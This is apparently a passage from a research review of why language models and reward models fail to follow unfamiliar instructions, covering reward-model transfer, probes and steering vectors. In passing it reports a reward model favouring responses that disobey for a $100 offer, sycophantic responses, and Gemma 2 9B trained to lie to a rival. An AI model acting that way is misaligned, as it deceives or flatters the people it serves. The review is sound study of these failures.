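| Webson and colleagues | Instruction that conflicts with the usual task | For people only |
| Sun and colleagues | Wording | Same questions with familiar wordings |
| Suzuki and colleagues | Added phrase | Same questions with the standard instruction |
| Dong and colleagues | Wording and details | Original version of each prompt |
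| Pyatkin and colleagues | Type of constraint | None |
| Yoon and colleagues | Type of constraint | Same requests without the constraint |
| Ren and colleagues | Constraints and settings | None |
| *IndicIFEval* | Language | English comparison, which doesn't test ability in the other language |

Where the questions stayed the same, the average scores give a lower limit on the conditional failure rate. Flan-T5 11B's average fell from 61.4% to 59.2% with new wordings, so at least 3.6% of its correct answers became wrong. Rewording alone can cause that much failure in a capable model. For Alpaca 7B on tasks with several categories, the limit is 49%, though some of its original correct answers were probably lucky guesses. For FLAN-UL2 on MMLU, adding a phrase with the word "questions" turned at least 66% of its correct answers into failures.

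## Transfer in models trained to judge whether an instruction was followed

A model that fails an unfamiliar instruction may lack the necessary skill, or may have it but not use it. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, tried to separate these cases by also measuring how well a model does after training on the unfamiliar task. They studied models that judge responses instead of writing them, so difficulty in producing the output can't explain a failure. A model that fails to write "Canberra" backwards might still recognise that "arrebnaC" follows the instruction and "Canberra" does not.

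Developers use such judges to train the models that write responses. If the judge gives "Canberra" the higher score, training will teach those models to ignore the instruction.

### How a reward model compares two responses

A reward model is usually a language model that someone has modified to output a score instead of text. Clymer and colleagues took LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, removed the final layer that predicts the next token, and added a new layer that outputs a single number. They then trained the model on pairs of responses to the same instruction, one good and one bad. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard formula for turning the scores *r* into a probability:

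P(A is better than B) = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If response A scores 3 and response B scores 1, the model assigns an 88% probability to A being better. Training adjusts the model to score the good response in each pair higher than the bad one.

The training data show which response is better, but not why. In ordinary data, the response that follows the instruction is often also more accurate, helpful and natural. A reward model could learn to detect any of these qualities and rank the training pairs correctly.

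### Measuring transfer separately from capability

Each test in GENIES has a source task, which supplies the training pairs, and a target task, which supplies the test pairs. It uses three measures of accuracy on the target task. S is the accuracy after training on the source task, T is the accuracy after training on the target task, and Z is the accuracy with no training. For Z, the pretrained model simply chooses the response to which it assigns the higher average log-probability per token. The two main measures are then

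elicitation = S ÷ T

differential elicitation = (S − Z) ÷ T

Suppose S is 60%, T is 90% and Z is 50%. Elicitation is 60 ÷ 90, or about 67%, and differential elicitation is (60 − 50) ÷ 90, or about 11%. The model gets about two-thirds as many pairs right as it could, but very little of that comes from the source training.

Even 67% is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that guesses between two responses will be right half the time. If T is 95%, guessing gives an elicitation of 50 ÷ 95, or about 53%. Clymer and colleagues interpret elicitation as the share of pairs the model judges correctly out of those it is able to judge, but this ignores lucky guesses. Subtracting 50 percentage points from both accuracies corrects for guessing, which in the example gives (60 − 50) ÷ (90 − 50), or 25%.

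T is only an estimate of what the model could already do. The researchers used at most 650 target examples to measure it, partly to avoid teaching the model new skills, but they suspect that the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA still learned how to solve hard puzzles about ordering materials by density, on which it scored 99%. Some target tasks also contained giveaways. In the tests of sycophancy, or pandering to the user, certain prompts always went with the right answer, so the researchers measured T on a version without them. When T is too high, elicitation makes the source training look less effective than it was.

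### Large changes of task and tests for a wrong rule

The full study has 69 pairs of source and target tasks, called distribution shifts, in eight categories. In six categories, the target differs greatly from the source, but the differences aren't meant to expose any particular mistake. The target may require a different skill, be harder, contain better responses, look less like internet text, use another language or encoding, or put the same skill in a new context. For example, a model may train on pairs of Python programs and then judge answers about US history.

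The other two categories test whether the model has learned a wrong rule. In one shift, the better response is always shorter in training and always longer in the test. Other shifts check whether the model favours responses with human failings, such as common misconceptions or a willingness to disobey for money.

For the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, average elicitation was 85% across the large changes of task but only 53% on the shifts that test for a wrong rule. If T is 95%, these figures correspond to accuracies of about 81% and 50%. After correcting for guessing, elicitation is 68% on the large changes of task and almost zero on the shifts that test for a wrong rule.

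The good results can look like evidence of a general ability to recognise instruction following. Training on Python programs gave 87% elicitation on US history, and 96% on programs in an altered version of Python. But models with the same training did badly on other tasks, as this selection of results shows:

| Source task | Target task | S | Z | T | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python programs | Science questions with a request for a wrong answer | 42.4% | 18.4% | 95.2% | 45% |
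| Python programs | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 58.8% | 40.7% | 93.9% | 63% |
| Maths | Offers of a reward for disobeying | 45.6% | 48.3% | 91.9% | 50% |
| Abstract pattern puzzles | Reasoning questions with a tempting wrong answer | 13.2% | 36.8% | 100.0% | 13% |
| Abstract pattern puzzles | Responses that pander to the user | 94.4% | 51.6% | 96.8% | 98% |

The science questions are the closest to the wrapped questions in the rest of this subject, since the instruction is to give a wrong answer. Without training, the model succeeded on only 18.4% of the pairs, so it must have assigned a higher probability to the true answer than to the false one in over 80% of them. Training on a general mixture of instructions and exam questions lowered accuracy further. The differential elicitation was −9%, which implies an accuracy of roughly 10%. The reward model therefore scored the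 true answer higher about nine times in ten, too often for ignorance to be the cause. A T of 95% shows that a few hundred relevant examples were enough to correct the failure.

Models sometimes performed well despite such a shift. A model trained only on abstract pattern-completion puzzles rejected 94.4% of responses that pandered to the user. It is unclear why those puzzles would help, and the same training gave the worst result in the table on the reasoning questions.

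### An offer of $100 for disobeying

In a simplified example from the reward test, the task is to name an animal that barks. The prompt forbids a response in all capitals, then says that one would earn $100. Both "Dog" and "DOG" name the animal, but only "Dog" follows the instruction. The money is irrelevant because the prompt states what the responder must do, though a person in a story might well take it. Clymer and colleagues conclude that reward models score a response by how well it matches the behaviour of a character from internet text, not by whether it follows the instruction.

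The paper also reports that the model preferred blatantly disobedient responses after training on the general mixture, but the averages don't support such a strong claim. Differential elicitation was 2%, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 50%, or chance. The model may have consistently chosen the disobedient response for some kinds of reward and the obedient one for others, or the offer may have confused it. T was about 92%, so the model could have learned to judge these pairs, but training on ordinary instructions did not elicit that ability. None of the other training methods in the detailed results raised accuracy above about 51%.

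The model learned a much clearer wrong rule in the length test. After training on pairs in which the better response was always shorter, it chose the shorter response almost every time, even on test pairs in which the longer one was always better. It still did so when 10% of the training pairs came from the target task. On most of the other shifts tested this way, six target examples among 650 changed the outcome completely. In those cases, the original training pairs were consistent with several rules, and the few target examples determined which one the model used.

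### The preference for likely text

The likelihood of the text best predicted where the reward model would fail. Across the 69 shifts, S had a correlation of 0.7 with Z, so the reward model tended to do badly where the pretrained model found the correct response less likely. Capability can't explain this, because T was high almost everywhere and barely correlated with S (below 0.07). On individual pairs, the reward model agreed with the likelihood rule, which picks the more likely response, slightly more often (70%) than it chose the response that followed the instruction (66%).

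This is more surprising in a reward model than in a model that writes text. A model that writes text gets a preference for likely text from pretraining, but a reward model's new scoring layer starts with random values, so it has no such preference. Swapping the labels for good and bad responses in the training data would teach the reward model the opposite preferences.

There is only weak evidence for the simple explanation that the reward model learns during training that likely text is usually better. The model could have learned this, because the likelier response was the better one in 78% of the training pairs for the large changes of task, and in 67% for the tests of a wrong rule. But it should then have relied on this shortcut more when the shortcut worked better in training, and Clymer and colleagues found only a weak relationship of this kind, with a correlation of 0.2.

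They also trained models on tasks in which the better response was usually the less likely one. A model that used likelihood as a shortcut should have learned to prefer unlikely text, and the correlation between S and Z should have turned negative. Instead, the correlation disappeared. This counts against the simple account but doesn't rule it out, because many of these training tasks were narrow. In the sycophancy data, for example, the good responses often shared the same words, so the model could have used those words instead of likelihood.

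The researchers tentatively suggest that pretraining makes some features easier to learn than others. A model that has read much text by agreeable, helpful people may represent agreeableness clearly, and a small amount of training may then teach it to base its score on that feature. Agreeable responses would also tend to be likely text, but the score would depend on their agreeableness rather than their likelihood. The researchers describe their evidence for this as weak.

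*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) supports part of the idea. It compared reward models based on Llama with others based on Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma reward model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while a Llama reward model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, favoured "Freedom". The pretrained models' word probabilities differed in a similar way. When the researchers trained their own reward models on about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. Removing most of the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs or more.

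By contrast, *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) reports that base models with distinct preferences converged on similar ones after reward training, and attributes most of the final bias to that training. The amount of data may matter. The reward models in GENIES were trained on only about 650 pairs per task, so pretraining probably influenced them much more than it would a commercial reward model. The results for love and freedom also concern values expressed in single words, which may behave differently from judgements about instructions.

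A preference for likely text also appears in ordinary language models prompted to act as judges. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), most of the judges favoured more likely responses, and likelihood affected their verdicts more than it affected human raters' verdicts. But likelihood explains only part of how judges behave. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference for an answer and how unlikely the text was under that model. The judge also tended to prefer English answers to Chinese ones of equal likelihood.

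### Model size and internal representations

Larger models transferred better across the large changes of task, and their accuracy rose faster than Z did. On the tests for a wrong rule, larger models did no better on average. Their mistakes also overlapped more with those of the likelihood rule, though one would expect less overlap if they were moving from text likelihood towards a general idea of following instructions. Results from small models predicted those from larger ones well. Across the shifts, accuracies for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA correlated at 0.95 with those for the 30-billion-parameter version. The study covered only a tenfold range of sizes, from 3 billion to 30 billion parameters.

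Clymer and colleagues also tested methods that read the model's internal activations instead of training it to produce a score. The most successful, Mass Mean Shift, averages the activations for good responses and subtracts the average for bad ones. The difference serves as a direction for instruction-following. The method compares two new responses by checking which one's activations lie further in that direction.

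The benchmark consists of 15 of the hardest shifts. Mass Mean Shift had an average differential elicitation of 12% on these, compared with 4% for LoRA, the standard fine-tuning method. A model that matched T on every shift would reach 48%. Mass Mean Shift was close to chance or worse on six of the 15 shifts. It was also less accurate than LoRA on data like its training data (86% compared with 94%), so a better fit to the training task did not mean better transfer.

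Most of Mass Mean Shift's advantage over LoRA seems to come from the length test. Averaging the results for all 15 shifts gives about 15% for Mass Mean Shift and 8% for LoRA, slightly different from the reported averages. Without the length test, the averages are 11% and 9%. Mass Mean Shift clearly helped a model ignore length, but there is much less evidence that it found a general representation of instruction following. Newer internal measurements also transfer only in some cases. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes for several kinds of truth worked on one another's data in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but failed to detect sycophancy.

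### Weaknesses in the data and the models

The largest model in GENIES was a first-generation LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. The researchers compressed all the models to save memory, which may have reduced their accuracy. The study also covers only classifiers. A model that misjudges a pair might still write a good response. Using a mostly accurate classifier to train another model might also work poorly, because the model being trained can learn to exploit the classifier's few mistakes.

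ChatGPT wrote all of the data for 24 of the 68 datasets and some of the data for another 33. An undergraduate checked samples from seven datasets and agreed with the intended answer for about 94% of the pairs. Agreement was only 61% for one of the seven, where the task was to predict which comment in an online debate got more votes. For most of the partly generated datasets, ChatGPT wrote only the bad responses. Another possible explanation for the good results across large changes of task is therefore that a reward model may have learned to recognise the style of ChatGPT's intentionally subtly bad responses. This style might carry over from Python to history even if no idea of following instructions did.

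The benchmark also defines instruction following generously, counting a response as a failure only if it egregiously violates any commonsense reading of the instruction. Most pairs contrast a clear failure with a clear success. In practice, judges often have to detect a single broken constraint in an otherwise good response.

### Newer judges on unfamiliar instructions

RewardBench 2 tests this harder kind of judgement. Its section on precise instructions has 160 requests, each with a constraint such as answering without the letter "u". The reward model has to give the highest score to the one response out of four that satisfies the constraint, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best model in 2025, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, succeeded 66.3% of the time, and many others scored around 40%. The same model scored 98.4% at telling relevant responses from ones that missed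 the point of the request. Some of the failures on precise instructions may reflect a lack of skill, since models often have trouble identifying individual letters, but the test has no equivalent of T to show which ones.

The results were worse when judges had to rank several responses. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) contains 842 instructions with about five constraints each. All the responses to an instruction came from one model, which made it harder to rank them by style. The score is the correlation between the judge's ranking and the human ranking, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means no relationship. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.609 when it checked the constraints one at a time from a list, compared with 0.755 for people. Without the list, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.513, and the best dedicated reward model, again from Skywork, scored 0.133.

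Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that dedicated reward models generalise poorly, but the weaker models they are built on could also explain it. A reward model based on Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.124, whereas the similar Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.054 when prompted to act as a judge. Reward training may therefore have helped these models a little, though they remained far behind the best general ones. Settling the question would require training the same reward models on constraints like those in the test and measuring how much they improve.

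Some reward models barely use the question. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, used a reward model to pick the best of 16 solutions to maths problems. This raised average accuracy from 64.4% to 66.5% when the reward model was given the problem, and to 66.1% when it was given only the solutions. It seems to have judged mainly whether each solution was coherent. That works when every solution addresses the right problem, but it would be of little use if a coherent solution answered a different request. The problem still had some effect on the reward model's scores, which changed more when the researchers replaced the numbers in the problem than when they removed the problem.

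Training on more domains does not reliably improve performance on new ones. In *RM-OPD* (2026), a reward model trained on three specialist domains scored 60.98% on ordinary chat, up from 59.43% before. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes a judge trained to predict whether an AI agent's attempt at a task will succeed. It worked fairly well on attempts by unfamiliar models, but on unfamiliar benchmarks it did no better than the same system without training.

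### Judges that know a different answer

A judge can also fail because the instruction conflicts with something it knows. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told 13 general language models to grade answers by comparing them with a supplied reference answer, then replaced the reference with a false one. The models should then have passed answers that matched the false reference and failed the true answer.

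On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the false reference was a random answer of the same general type. A judge that relied entirely on its own knowledge would have passed every true answer and failed every false one, scoring 0%. A judge that passed an answer only if it agreed with both the reference and its own knowledge would have failed everything and scored 50%. GPT-4o's score is close to the second judge's, and most errors across judges were rejections of answers that matched the false reference. Llama 3.3 70B scored only 36.2%, so it must have passed at least 28% of the answers that contradicted the reference.

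The study included a control to check that the judges could compare an answer with a reference. Accuracy hardly changed when the replacement matched what the judge believed, even though the original dataset had a different answer. The judges could therefore make the comparison, but conflict with their knowledge made them unreliable at it.

Some of the random references were so implausible that a careful human grader might have suspected a mistake. For example, the reference answer to a question about the best goalkeeper was a person who had never played football. When the false references were plausible, GPT-4o lost 22 points on the science questions instead of 49. GPT-5 lost less than 3 points on every dataset with either kind of reference, so a stronger model could follow the grading instruction almost every time, even when it knew the reference was wrong.

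## Signals inside the model that predict success or failure

When a model asked to write its answer backwards prints "Canberra" instead of "arrebnaC", the output doesn't show whether the model represented the instruction but defaulted to the usual spelling, or barely represented the instruction at all. Researchers look for the difference in the model's activations, the numbers the network computes for each token at each layer. Probing reads information from the activations, and steering changes them to see whether the output changes too.

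### Reading a signal and changing it

To build a probe for instruction following, a researcher gives a model many prompts and records whether each response complies. The researcher then takes the activations at one layer and one token, often the last token of the prompt. These form a list of several thousand numbers, *h*. A linear probe gives each number a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

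Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that successes score higher than failures. The researcher then tests the probe on prompts it was not trained on.

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

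Steering adds a multiple of some direction *d*, such as the probe's weights, to the activations while the model is running:

new activations = h + α × d

If shifting the model's activations along the probe's direction makes it comply more often, and random shifts of the same size don't, the direction influences behaviour. Without such a test, a probe shows only that a classifier can read the information, which the model itself may not use.

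It can also be unclear what a probe is detecting. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) told models a secret bit, 0 or 1, in a game that required them to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be detecting either one. After reinforcement learning, Gemma 2 9B lied to the rival every time. On the conversations with the rival, this probe's AUROC for the true bit was 0.006, almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the true bit. However, the prompt states the bit, so the probe may only be detecting a copy of it.

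Probes can also pick up the format of a task. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-14B's activations that distinguished three kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But the questions for each kind came from a different dataset, so the probe could succeed by recognising the dataset. When they removed information about the dataset, the number of options and the response length from the activations, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, roughly chance.

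That drop doesn't show that the model represents all three kinds of reasoning in the same way. The dataset and the kind of reasoning coincide exactly, so removing one also removes the other. The small steering test used at most 15 questions that the model had got wrong. The chosen direction corrected 40% of them, compared with an average of 32% for random directions. The paper's title therefore claims more than its evidence supports, but its warning is sound. A high score can't show which of two properties a probe detects when the two always occur together.

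### A direction that predicts compliance

In *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) combined 100 tasks, such as writing a résumé, with five types of instruction, such as including certain keywords, avoiding certain words or ending with an exact phrase. A program checked whether four models' responses followed the instructions. The researchers trained probes on each model's internal activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probes predicted compliance fairly well on new tasks, but not on new types of instruction.

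| Model | Probe's AUROC on new tasks | AUROC from knowing only the type of instruction | Probe's AUROC on new types |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

A probe could predict success just by recognising the type of instruction, because some types were much easier than others. LLaMA-2 13B included required keywords 87% of the time but avoided forbidden words only 28% of the time. This is a simpler explanation of the probe results than Heo and colleagues' suggestion that models may "know" in advance whether they will comply. The third column shows how well prompts could be ranked using only the success rate for their type, if the test pooled all five types, as the paper's description suggests. This ranking would do slightly better than the actual probes in every model,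 but it would not help with a new type of instruction.

The results therefore don't show that activations distinguish success from failure within a single type of instruction. A separate probe for each type would test this. Adding more types didn't produce a general signal either. With 23 types of instruction and 20 tasks for each, average AUROC on new types stayed between 0.41 and 0.57.

Steering gives better evidence that the direction matters. Adding the direction at the last layer raised compliance by 2 to 6 percentage points (from 58% to 64% for Mistral, for example), while adding random directions lowered it by 2 to 8 points. GPT-4 rated the quality of the responses about as highly as before. The researchers derived the direction from the same prompts they tested it on, but the results were only slightly worse when they used separate prompts. Most failures remained in both cases.

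Heo and colleagues also found that rewording a prompt moved its activations along this direction more than making the task more familiar or the instruction easier did. They conclude that phrasing plays a large part in whether a model complies. But the test used only 20 prompts that forbade certain words, and it did not measure whether the rewording improved compliance.

### A separate vector for each instruction

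Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, found directions without using examples of success and failure. They gave a model the same request with and without an instruction, such as a request for facts about Lionel Messi with or without a demand for JSON. The average difference in activations at the last token is the vector for that instruction:

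v = average of (h with the instruction − h without it)

They then scaled the vector and added it at one layer while the model responded to new requests.

Without a format instruction in the prompt, four models met the requirement by chance about 10% of the time, and steering raised this to about 30%. With the instruction, the models already complied 60 to 90% of the time, and steering clearly helped two of the four. This gain is consistent with a written instruction sometimes being too weak to override a model's default behavior, but strengthening the signal would also help if the model had barely encoded the instruction.

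The vectors capture the general kind of instruction better than its details. Steering helped little with instructions to end with an exact sentence, probably because the vector was an average over many different sentences. A vector for brevity helped Phi-3 keep to limits of one to five sentences. Steering also made some responses repetitive or partly nonsensical.

The vector for "don't use this word" made the word more likely to appear. Subtracting the vector for including the word was much better at keeping it out. Forbidding a word may therefore partly activate it, which could help explain why the models tested by Heo and colleagues avoided forbidden words only 19 to 36% of the time. But those words were also hard to avoid. One prompt asked for a software engineer's résumé without the words "resume", "software", "engineer" or "experience".

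Vectors from instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models also helped the pretrained versions follow instructions. For the 2-billion-parameter model, they worked better than vectors from the pretrained model itself. The pretrained model could evidently act on a clear signal for an instruction, which supports the idea that tuning partly activates abilities the model already gained in pretraining.

### The search for a general mechanism

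None of this is evidence of one internal mechanism for following all instructions. Stolfo and colleagues needed a separate vector for each format and each keyword, and Heo and colleagues' probes did not work on new types of instruction.

Rocchetti and Ferrara tested the idea more directly, on nine tasks ranging from word counts and JSON to sentiment and formality. Averaged over layers and token positions, a general probe trained on all nine tasks was right 72% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B, while nine probes trained on one task each averaged 76%. The gap was wider in Gemma 2 2B (68% and 75%) and Qwen2.5-0.5B (63% and 71%). These differences are modest, but they don't establish that the tasks share a signal, because the general probe could do well by learning nine unrelated patterns.

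Transfer between tasks is a better test, and it was mostly weak. There were exceptions, such as a probe trained on topics in Llama that scored 78 to 87% on sentiment and on avoiding a word. Probes for structural requirements such as length passed 90% accuracy within the first layers, while those for sentiment and topic peaked in later layers.

In another test, Rocchetti and Ferrara removed the information that one task's probe relied on from the activations, then checked whether the other probes still worked. The other probes usually did, and removing what the general probe used made little difference to most of them. Although the researchers call this a causal test, only the probes received the altered activations, so it can't show which information the models use to follow instructions.

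Two ways of requesting the same task seem to involve different parts of a model. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared written instructions with worked examples for tasks such as naming a country's capital. For each method, they identified the 20 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to correct answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two sets shared only 4 heads.

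Adding activations from the instruction heads to a prompt with no instruction raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. Adding the activations for examples as well usually raised it further, although in some models adding the same activations twice worked about as well. Examples may trigger a skill in a partly different way than instructions do, which could explain why three examples got Llama-3.1-8B to answer with a letter when the instruction alone usually failed.

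### Predicting success before the response begins

Rocchetti and Ferrara also found that their probes were close to 50% accurate on the tokens between the prompt and the response, but 85 to 95% accurate once the response began. They conclude that models monitor compliance as they write but do little planning beforehand. This seems to contradict the results of Heo and colleagues, whose probes worked before the response began.

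The source of the responses explains most of the conflict. Heo and colleagues let each model write its own response and predicted whether it would comply. Rocchetti and Ferrara collected responses in advance, from four language models and existing texts, and fed them to the models they were studying. The incorrect responses in their data were correct for a different version of the request, such as a 20-word sentence after a prompt that required five words.

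In these models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the text before it, so the activations at the end of the prompt are the same whether a correct or an incorrect response follows. No probe could distinguish the two cases at that point, even if the model had already planned its own response, so near-chance accuracy there can't show whether models plan. The high accuracy during the response shows only that the activations reflect whether a supplied text fits the prompt, not that models monitor their own writing. When Heo and colleagues tested probes halfway through the models' own responses, the AUROC was just 0.54 to 0.58.

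Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, also used models' own attempts, this time at maths and coding problems. Linear probes predicted success before the models wrote anything, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.91. The probes usually did better than predictions based on the problem's wording or length. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, for example, the probe reached 0.84 on maths, compared with 0.64 for a predictor based on the problem's wording.

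The probes may have been detecting how difficult the problems were. On one set of competition problems, they predicted how hard students had found each problem (a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87) more accurately than how often the model solved it (0.40 to 0.64). Solving a problem also differs from following an instruction about the answer. Still, these results show that activations at the end of a prompt can help predict a model's success, and that the prediction need not depend only on the prompt's wording or length.

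### How an instruction affects later processing

*Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) investigates when a model forms a representation of an instruction. It uses pairs of instructions that require different answers to the same query, such as one asking for the opposite of an adjective and another asking for its comparative form. The researchers ran OLMo-2 models on an instruction and a query, and saved the activations at the last token of the instruction, usually a full stop. They then replaced the instruction with a filler token, inserted the saved activations there, and measured how far the correct answer rose in the model's ranking of possible next tokens.

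The correct answer did move up, so the model had gathered usable information about the instruction in one place before it reached the query. Inserting the activations at two layers together could help more than the sum of the two separate effects:

effect of both layers > effect of one + effect of the other

Steering at a single layer may therefore underestimate how much a signal matters.

A probe could identify the instruction from these activations with over 98% accuracy, even in pretrained models. The probe may have relied partly on vocabulary, since different wordings of a request for an opposite probably share words. The later layers provide more evidence of how the model uses the instruction. In the 1-billion-parameter models, different instructions activated mostly the same attention heads in the early layers but different heads in the later ones. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude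 that the representation of the instruction selects which later pathways process the query. An error in this selection could make a model do the wrong task, but the study did not examine such errors.

They also conclude that a model's representations can select pathways in this way only after instruction tuning. Instruction tuning may just strengthen an existing ability, since the inserted activations helped pretrained models too. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, the post-trained versions benefited more.

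The first sentence of one instruction told the model to state whether an animal could fly, and the second told it to print "yes" or "no". The end of the first sentence contributed more pathways to the correct answer than the end of the second. If models settle on a task as soon as they read one complete instruction, a demand in the next sentence, such as printing the answer backwards, might have less influence. But this is a single example from very small models, and every prompt in the study put the instruction before the query.

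### A probe that finds hazards the model misses

The largest reported gap between a model's internal information and its output comes from medicine. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B 400 patient cases and asked it to identify any clinical hazard and recommend an action. Doctors had judged 144 of the cases hazardous. The model's replies flagged 65 of these (45%), but a probe on its activations separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. The researchers subtract the first percentage from the second and report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its output.

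The two figures measure different things. The share of hazards that a model flags is its sensitivity:

sensitivity = hazards flagged ÷ all hazards = 65 ÷ 144 = 45.1%

Sensitivity depends on how readily the model flags cases. A model that flags every case has a sensitivity of 100%, even if it can't distinguish a heart attack from a routine refill. AUROC measures only how well the scores rank the cases and doesn't depend on a cut-off. A model could rank every case perfectly and still miss most hazards because its cut-off for flagging them was too high.

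Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. At its best layer, the probe classified 96% of the cases correctly. The model's replies were right in 281 of the 400 cases, including 216 of the 256 benign cases, which they correctly left unflagged. That is 70%, or 26 points lower than the probe. The probe had an advantage because it learned from the doctors' labels how to separate benign cases from the others, while the model had only a short prompt.

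Scoring errors account for much of what remains. A program searched the replies for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalent advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better version of the program raised the model's measured sensitivity from 45.1% to 72.9%, so 40 of the 79 apparent misses were scoring errors. Some of the others could be too, because 21 of the hazards concerned privacy, for which a good reply may not need to mention a doctor or an ambulance.

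The probe's score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the hazardous cases came from one source. A doctor wrote 200 of the cases, and 132 of those were hazardous. The other 200 were real patient messages, of which only 12 were hazardous. A classifier that used only the source of a case would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe also reached 0.96 at the earliest layer measured, where the model has done little processing, which suggests that vocabulary and style were enough to separate most of the cases. Testing a probe only on the doctor's cases would better show what the model recognises.

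Basu and colleagues tried four ways of correcting the missed hazards by changing activations. One used Steerling-8B, a model that passes its processing through about 33,700 labelled medical concepts, and the other three used Qwen. In the table, "features" are patterns that a second network extracted from Qwen's activations. The last two methods use the average difference in activations between hazards that Qwen caught and those it missed, at different layers.

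| Change to the activations | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: suppress hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: suppress random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: strengthen hazard features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: add the difference at layer 22, high strength | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: add the difference at layer 23, standard strength | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
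| Qwen: add the difference at layer 23, highest strength | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing the hazard concepts worked no better than changing random ones. Strengthening either the hazard features or random features had no effect on any output. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But a working intervention would probably have altered at least one reply, so the intervention may have been faulty.

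Adding the difference at layer 23 did best, but only at the highest strength. At standard strength, it did no better than a random direction, which corrected 7 misses and lost 7 detections. The counts also leave out the 256 benign cases. If steering simply made Qwen more likely to recommend urgent action, it would correct some misses but also cause false alarms. Each method changed only one layer or set of concepts at a time, so the poor results don't show that the remaining errors can't be corrected.

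Basu and colleagues suggest that hospitals could instead use the probe as a separate alarm that sends suspicious cases to a person. The probe would need to tell hazardous messages from benign ones in messages from real patients, and the study's 12 real hazards are too few to show whether it can.

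## Whether reasoning before the answer closes the gap

Changing a model's activations corrects only some of its failures. Letting the model write out its reasoning before it answers is simpler. In the models trained on invented facts, writing down the recalled fact first removed most of the errors. A model can also restate the instruction and check a draft against it.

Reasoning could also widen the gap. It separates the instruction from the answer, sometimes by thousands of words. It may also draw the model towards solving the problem, so that a model told to translate a question answers it instead.

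### Knowing which tools a task needs and calling them

AI agents can call tools, which are outside programs such as a weather service. To compare what models know with what they do, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, asked 18 models which tools each of 1,076 tasks required. Separately, they let the models attempt the tasks and recorded which tools the models called. Some tasks needed tools throughout, some needed none, and mixed tasks needed them for only one part, such as a request for the capital of France and today's weather there.

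Their measure of the gap is a difference between two shares of the tasks:

gap = (judged correctly, acted wrongly) − (judged wrongly, acted correctly)

A model can have a gap of zero and still do badly. GPT-4o had a gap of zero on the mixed tasks because the two shares were equal, but it got both the judgement and the action wrong on 89% of them.

The result that most favours reasoning comes from two versions of Qwen3-235B:

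| Tasks | Version | Judged correctly | Acted correctly | Judged correctly, acted wrongly | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools needed throughout | Instruct | 97.1% | 54.5% | 43.9% | +42.58 |
| Tools needed throughout | Thinking | 96.5% | 94.5% | 4.3% | +1.96 |
| Mixed | Instruct | 4.1% | 8.4% | 3.8% | −4.35 |
| Mixed | Thinking | 6.4% | 15.6% | 4.2% | −9.16 |
| No tools needed | Instruct | 8.0% | 45.2% | 1.8% | −37.18 |
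| No tools needed | Thinking | 24.6% | 18.3% | 19.9% | +6.28 |

On the tasks that needed tools throughout, the model failed to act on 4% of its correct judgements, down from 45%. The researchers conclude that thinking mainly helps a model act on its correct judgements.

Another possible explanation is that the Thinking version calls tools more readily, which helps when every task needs them and hurts when none does. It called at least one tool on about 82% of the tasks that needed none, compared with 55% for the Instruct version. The Instruct version's 97% is also weak evidence of knowledge, because it wrongly named tools for 92% of the tasks that needed none. The two versions also differ in post-training.

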